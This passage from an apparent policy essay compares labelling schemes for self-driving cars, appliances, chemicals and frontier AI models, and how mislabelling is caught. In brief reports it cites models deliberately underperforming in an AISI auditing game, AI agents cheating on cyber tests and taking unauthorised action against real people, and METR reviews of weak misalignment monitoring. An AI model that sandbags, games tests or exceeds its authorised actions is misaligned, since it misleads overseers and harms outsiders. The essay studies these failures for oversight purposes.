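Under these categories, the two identical prototypes both count as vehicle testing if they turn at junctions, even though J3016 puts them at different levels because one company plans a supervised product and the other a driverless one. Koopman thinks that, with current technology, ordinary drivers cannot safely supervise a car that makes such turns. Both companies therefore need trained drivers, however they describe their plans. The same rule would have covered Uber's cars in 2016 and Tesla's beta in 2021.

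This answer is less satisfactory once the first company finishes its product, because a city-driving feature that motorists supervise would still count as a test vehicle or a defective product, however long it had been on sale. Koopman acknowledges that his view of turns might be controversial. A regulator that adopted this classification would in effect ban a type of car already on sale, which is a bigger decision than relabelling it. His 2024 proposal avoids this by putting such features in a separate Level 2+ with stricter rules.

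If the prototypes only follow a motorway, an observer can't classify them just by watching. They count as supervised automation if ordinary drivers would be at least as safe with the feature as without automated steering, and checking that requires crash data from many drivers. A company might also try to get around the rule on turns by having the driver press a button before each one and then arguing that the driver is making the turn.

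Koopman's scheme has no category for Level 3. A Level 3 car may rely on its driver to take over, so it isn't autonomous under the scheme, which requires an autonomous car to be able to stop safely without a driver taking over. It isn't supervised automation either, because its driver doesn't have to watch the road. Dropping Level 3 removes the category that buyers find hardest to understand, but makers of Level 3 features would have to redesign them.

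### One property and one audience per label

A label is easier to assign and check if it describes only one property. Anthropic's ASLs were confusing partly because they described both models and safeguards. Mobileye's *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* breaks the SAE levels into separate questions of whether the driver must watch the road, whether the driver must hold the wheel, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to reach safety by itself. A buyer can understand "eyes-on" without knowing J3016, and a carmaker can't easily call a system "eyes-off" if the driver has to watch the road.

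Several single-property labels take longer to read than one number. The EU's energy label for household appliances deals with this by making energy efficiency its main scale and showing other properties separately. A washing machine's label also shows water use per cycle and cycle length, according to Europe Direct's *New EU energy labels applicable from 1 March 2021*. An AI developer could similarly grade a model's cybersecurity ability and list its tested autonomy and safeguards separately.

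Regulators need more detail than buyers do, which is a reason to give them different labels. SAE International says J3016 isn't really aimed at the general public and publishes a simplified version for laypeople. PAVE likewise presents an earlier version of Koopman's categories as a complement to the SAE levels. But separate labels also let a company give each audience whichever answer suits the company, as Tesla did. To prevent this, the public label has to follow automatically from the regulatory one. For example, Seppelt and colleagues proposed the labels "driving" and "riding", and every Level 2 feature could be labeled "driving". A maker that wanted to advertise "riding" would then have to accept the duties of a higher level.

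### Crowded top tiers and labels that expire

The energy label also shows what happens when a scale stays the same while products improve. It began in the 1990s with classes A to G. As appliances became more efficient, officials added A+, A++ and A+++. According to Europe Direct, over 90% of products were in those three classes by early 2021. From 2014, fridges below A+ could not go on sale, so A+, which sounds excellent, was the worst class a shopper could buy. *European Union Re-scales Energy Label*, by the appliance-efficiency nonprofit CLASP, reports that "A+++" motivated consumers less than "A" had.

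The EU returned to a plain A to G scale for fridges and several other products in March 2021. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich had tested the change beforehand with 1,099 people in Germany (*Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, 2021). Each person imagined their fridge had broken down, then chose between two fridges six times. The fridges differed in price, size, warranty, customer rating and energy class. One group saw the old classes, another the new ones, and a third both.

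| | Old label | New label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes shown, best to worst | A+++, A++, A+ | B, E, G | Both sets |
| Extra amount people would pay for the best class over the worst | €331 | €564 | €331 |
| Estimated market share of the best class | 37% | 53% | 37% |

The new label made the best fridges more attractive, but only when people saw it alone. Faure and colleagues suggest that people who saw both labels may have dismissed the information as inconsistent. The choices were hypothetical, which tends to inflate the amounts people say they would pay, though this matters less for comparing the groups. The new label also changed the colours as well as the letters. All three classes were green under the old label, but only the best was green under the new one, so colour may explain part of the effect.

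Carmakers' "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" look like the energy label's extra classes and, like those classes, they make it harder to see where a product sits on the scale. However, a scale for dangerous abilities can't copy the EU's solution of moving the cut-offs when products improve. That makes sense for fridges because an energy class compares them with each other, but an AI model that can attack critical systems is no less dangerous when its rivals can too. If most new models reach Critical, OpenAI would do better to add a separately named tier above it than to raise the cut-off and exempt some models from the tier's requirements.

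Dating each rating would still help, because a rating describes a model and its tools as they were when the developer tested them. The EU expects to rescale its energy label about every ten years, which would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for new testing after six months of accumulated improvements, and a rating could lapse on a similar schedule unless the developer renewed it. But renewal would cost money and give the developer regular chances to change the definitions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks, but gives them 30 days to do so. A developer could therefore loosen a tier and release a model under it before outsiders learned of the change.

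The switch from an old label to a new one should be short. Shops had two weeks to replace most of the old energy labels, though the old labels could stay on some appliances until November 2021. Results for people who saw both labels suggest that the short deadline was sensible.

### The higher tier as the default

A developer that has to prove a model is dangerous before raising its tier benefits from testing weakly. If uncertain cases go in the higher tier instead, the developer needs good evidence to get the lower one, and weak testing makes that harder. A safety margin in the test cut-off has a similar effect, although the developer still controls how thoroughly it tests.

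The default has to cover everything the duties depend on. OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity rating but not to the model's autonomy, so it left out one of the safeguards.

Putting doubtful cases in the higher tier by default also makes that tier larger. In appliedAI's study of business AI systems, this would have raised the high-risk share from 18% to 58%. That is a heavy burden if most of the added systems only schedule repairs or sort invoices. The default therefore suits a few models that could cause mass casualties better than it suits ordinary software, where clearer definitions would remove much of the doubt with less burden.

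### Reasons published with the rating

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. A developer that gives reasons for its rating makes specific claims that others can test, so a false rating becomes riskier. The law exempts false statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also makes it hard to punish a developer for interpreting ambiguous test results optimistically.

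Self-classification has a longer record under the EU's rules on hazardous chemicals. Companies classify many of their own substances, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes the results in an inventory. When ECHA launched the inventory, it noted that some companies had classified the same substance differently. ECHA (2013) expected the entries to converge on one or a few classifications per substance, and set up online discussion rooms where companies could settle their differences.

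Publishing companies' classifications of chemicals doesn't seem to have been enough to make them accurate. DGUV's *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, a guide by Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that most substances now have numerous different classifications. Some differences are legitimate, because one company's product may contain an impurity or come as a powder. Others may be mistakes, and readers usually can't tell which because the inventory doesn't normally give the reasons. Readers would have the same problem if AI developers published only a tier.

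Chemical companies sometimes misclassify their own products, even though they have detailed legal criteria. ECHA's *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019) reports checks on 3,391 mixtures, such as cleaning products and paints, in 29 countries. Inspectors found that 17% were classified incorrectly. The share across the whole market would be lower if inspectors concentrated on products they suspected. Even so, the errors suggest that AI developers may also misclassify their systems, especially since they often write their own criteria.

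Similar research on driving levels and AI thresholds seems scarce. A simple study would give several independent classifiers the same evidence and measure how often they choose the same tier. The researchers would have to allow for chance, because two people who each put 80% of systems in the lower tier at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement of 84% would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

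### An outside body that assigns or confirms the tier

An outside assessor has less to gain from a false label than the maker does, unless the maker chooses and pays the assessor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed the market for audits to reward accuracy, and the auditors' reports became more truthful.

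Assessors of AI models have to interpret indirect tests, whereas auditors in Gujarat could measure chimney emissions directly. Interpretation leaves more room to favour the developer, so who pays the assessor probably matters at least as much for AI as it did in Gujarat. An outside body also needs access to the model and enough skilled staff, and waiting for its decision can delay a harmless product.

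An early version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo audits from 2030. The California State Assembly explained that the delay would give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors and to report how far these were involved with each new frontier model, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

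### Fixed tiers and safety arguments

Instead of assigning a tier, a regulator can ask the maker to argue that its particular system is safe. Anthropic moved in this direction when it replaced fixed levels for future models with descriptions of the argument a developer should be able to make. Such arguments can cover details that a tier leaves out. A valet parking system and a city taxi can both be Level 4, but a good argument for the parking system would cover children behind parked cars, while one for the taxi would cover motorway speeds and drunk pedestrians.

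Safety arguments are harder to compare than tiers. One AI developer might argue that its model can't carry out a cyberattack, and another that its monitoring would stop one. A regulator can't rank these claims without judging the evidence for each. A weak argument is also hard to penalise, because it may contain no false statements. A tier with observable criteria gives the regulator a definite claim to check.

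The two approaches can work together, as they do in California, where the maker of a car at Level 3 or above must present a safety case before selling it. Koopman would let carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards that the industry has already agreed on, including UL 4600, of which he is the main author. He also wants independent assessment and public crash data. This is a stronger form of self-certification than a carmaker's description of its own plans.

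Under a combined system, the most harmful error is falsely claiming to be below the tier where a safety case is first required. A company that wrongly calls its car Level 2 never has to submit a safety case, so officials can't examine one for weaknesses.

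## How misclassification is detected

Penalties deter false labeling only if somebody detects it. An investigator can compare a label with the maker's other statements, the product's record in use, the results of a new test or what employees know. Each comparison misses errors that another would catch, so a label that passes one may still be wrong.

### Comparing a maker's statements

The easiest check is to compare what a company tells buyers, investors and regulators. The California DMV, for example, could use Tesla's own Level 2 classification as evidence against its advertising. The comparison can't establish which of two contradictory statements is true, or detect a falsehood that a company tells all three groups.

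It is sometimes useful to compare the public and private versions of a document. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the central estimate was a speed-up factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

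Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends largely on whether the rate of progress doubles. Readers would have placed the company below that threshold based on the public report, but roughly at it based on the private one. Neither report was false, and few outsiders see both.

### Covert applications

When an outside body awards a label, investigators can test that body by submitting applications it should reject. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used this method to test Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. The label was worth money because states were going to spend about $300 million in federal funds on rebates for efficient products, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010).

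The Los Angeles Times article *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label* reports that GAO invented four companies and submitted 20 fake products to Energy Star, which approved 15, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. One approved product was a "room air cleaner" that, judging by the picture on its maker's website, was a space heater with fly paper and a feather duster stuck to it. Real companies asked to buy two of the certified products because Energy Star had listed the invented firms as partners. GAO mainly blamed Energy Star's failure to verify the energy savings that manufacturers reported.

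Better-informed staff might have caught the space heater by looking at it. Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, notes that some of the fake products were believable and came with invented data showing better performance than anything on the market. Only a laboratory test could have exposed those. Energy Star overhauled its certification after the report, and from 2011 it required manufacturers to get approval from an independent certifier, based on tests in a recognised laboratory.

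GAO tested how carefully Energy Star checked submissions, not whether manufacturers were honest. Energy Star approved 75% of the fake submissions, but most real manufacturers may still have sent accurate data.

Few of the labels for cars and AI can be tested with covert applications, because makers mostly assign those labels themselves. Officials could test the EU's register of exempted AI systems this way by entering an invented recruitment tool with a weak justification and seeing whether any authority asked for the assessment behind it.

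AISI has run a similar exercise on methods for testing AI models. In an "auditing game" published in December 2025, one team prepared models that deliberately underperformed, and another team tried ten methods of detecting them. The auditors could not reliably tell which models were doing this.

### Crash reports

Crashes can provide evidence about a driving feature beyond what its maker advertises. Since 2021 NHTSA has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order, which covers Level 2 driver assistance as well as automated driving at Levels 3 to 5. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* explains that companies had to report a crash if the technology was running at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The 30-second window meant that a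 company still had to report such a crash if the system handed back control just before impact.

NHTSA loosened the order from 16 June 2025. It extended the one-day deadline for reports to five days (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies no longer had to report some automated-vehicle crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage (Automotive Service Association, *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2025), or crashes that another company had already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule.

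NHTSA warns that different companies sometimes reported the same crash with different details. Ending duplicate reports makes the crash counts cleaner but removes a useful check, because an investigator would want to know if a carmaker and its software supplier disagreed about what the system was doing.

Crash reports rarely show that a feature has been assigned the wrong SAE level. J3016 bases the level on design intent, so a Level 4 car that keeps crashing is unsafe but still Level 4. Crash reports are better at showing how people use a feature. If many drivers using a Level 2 feature hit obstacles in plain view without braking or steering, they were probably treating it like Level 3. A regulator could use this as evidence that the marketing misled them, but would still have to rule out other explanations, such as ordinary distraction.

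The data have large gaps. Near misses don't count as crashes, even if a driver prevented a crash by grabbing the wheel. The reports don't include the total distance each company's cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can also report only the crashes they learn of, so a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will seem to have more crashes than one that depends on customers to call.

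### Independent testing

An outside tester can look for a dangerous ability before it does any harm. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The target was a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders had planned for likely attacks, put the design through a security review and left no intentional way in, so a model could succeed only by finding an unintended one.

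GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

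The institute says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The test closely matched one of the two ways to qualify as Critical, which is to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for rating ability but provides little evidence of what users of the public version could do. The attack was also easier than a real one because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. If Sol had the same head start, its failure suggests that the error did not make the task trivial.

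Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence about Zero Energy. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all the attempts were on the same network, so they can't show how often the model would find a way into other networks.

The security laboratory Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares its success rates with Sol's.

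| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty grades are also rough labels. Both testers found a large gap between Sol and Astra, which supports OpenAI's decision to rate them differently. The unsolved Elite challenges are some evidence against a Critical rating, but they bear only on the part of the definition that requires exploits "of all severity levels".

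Independent tests are better at showing that a rating is too low than that it is too high. A single unaided break-in by a model can reveal a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not set one. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

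Testers also need the developer's help to run a model without its safeguards, and somewhere safe to run it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It had also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so testers need to check what a model did as well as its score.

### Outside review of the reasoning

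Even when a developer's tests are good, its conclusion may be wrong or poorly supported. Outside reviewers can find such errors if the developer shows them its argument. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument from February that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence anyway because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

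In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers also doubted that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

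A low risk rating could become outdated with the next model if the risk is low only because the models can't yet do enough damage, but it might remain valid for several more if good safeguards kept the risk low.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

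METR had much better access for its next assessment, which asked how much faster Anthropic's research had become. According to Brinsa, from August to late October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and talked to researchers. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A company that relied on such impressions would have classified itself as far above a threshold when, based on METR's evidence, it was near it.

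METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a plausible commercial concern, but the public can't check the redacted evidence and has to rely on METR's judgement.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team has, and that it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic announced the access on 15 October, while METR was still working on this assessment. Access matters because a reviewer who reads only a company's report can't find problems that the company has missed. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers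 had lasted eleven months before it noticed. Classifiers are its main ASL-3 protection against misuse, so for most of a year the safeguards may have been weaker than their label implied.

### Clustering below a threshold

Statisticians can look for signs of false labels without access to a company's files if the tier begins at a known cut-off and companies report the relevant number for many products. About as many products should normally fall just below the cut-off as just above it. If far more fall on the side with lighter duties, somebody is probably adjusting the products or the numbers.

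Duflo and colleagues found that the readings reported by Gujarat's pollution auditors clustered just below the legal limit. To check whether the readings were false, the researchers had independent teams remeasure the emissions. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but the new measurements put the share at 59%. Remeasuring was essential because an honest plant that adjusts its equipment to meet a limit may also end up just below it.

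The same method could work for training compute. Suppose 40 models have declared figures within 10% of the EU's threshold, 30 of them below it and 10 above. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 30 or more falling below would be about 1 in 900. The developers may not have lied, since they can legally stop training early to stay under the threshold. An official would have to check their computing records to tell avoidance from false reporting.

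Looking for clustering is much less useful for OpenAI's and Anthropic's ratings, because each company rates only a few models a year. If scores near a cut-off were equally likely to fall on either side, four out of four would fall just below it by chance once in 16 times. The method can't be used on SAE levels, because they aren't based on a numerical score.

### Reports from employees

Employees can know things that no outside test will reveal, such as what a carmaker intends a prototype to become. At Nate, at least one employee knew that almost nothing was automated.

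California's SB 53 protects some employees who report such problems at AI companies. Frontier developers may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made the report every month.

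SB 53 limits its whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that a rating is false has to rely on general employment law. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

An employee can report only what somebody inside the company knows or suspects. If weak tests lead everyone at a developer to believe wrongly that a model is below a threshold, protecting whistleblowers won't uncover the mistake.

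### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to require providers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents and information, including records of training compute. It can do this without waiting for an employee to come forward. If the material is not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can demand access to the model and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so.

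The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers risk the same fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, so a false compute figure could lead to a fine even if the model is harmless.

Officials can detect an understated compute figure fairly easily by checking the developer's computing records. Judging whether a developer underestimated a model's abilities is harder, because the Commission's experts have as much trouble eliciting those abilities as anyone else. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. A model that a company keeps for internal use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, may therefore be outside the Commission's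 authority.

National authorities oversee most systems that the Act classifies by use. They can re-examine a system that its provider has exempted from the high-risk tier, and the Act provides for fines if the provider misclassified it to avoid that tier's duties. This will matter more once those duties begin to apply in December 2027.

### How often a flagged label is wrong

Any of these checks can flag a correct label. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong. If the check catches 80% of the wrong labels and also flags 5% of the correct ones, it flags 80 wrong labels and 45 correct ones. Of the 125 flagged labels, 64% are wrong. The check misses the other 20 wrong labels.

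The same check is much less reliable when wrong labels are rare.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged labels that are wrong | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65 | 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 125 | 64% | 20 |
| 30% | 275 | 87% | 60 |

In the first row, a regulator that penalised every flagged label would mostly punish innocent companies, so it should treat a flag as a reason to investigate further. In the 10% case, suppose the regulator runs a second check on the 125 flagged labels, and this check is as accurate as the first and independent of it. The second check would flag about 64 of the 80 wrong labels and about two of the 45 correct ones, so about 97% of the labels flagged twice would be wrong.

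However, if the regulator acted only on labels flagged twice, it would miss 36 of the 100 wrong labels instead of 20. The second check also adds much less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. For example, two reviewers who read the same company report are likely to miss the same omissions.
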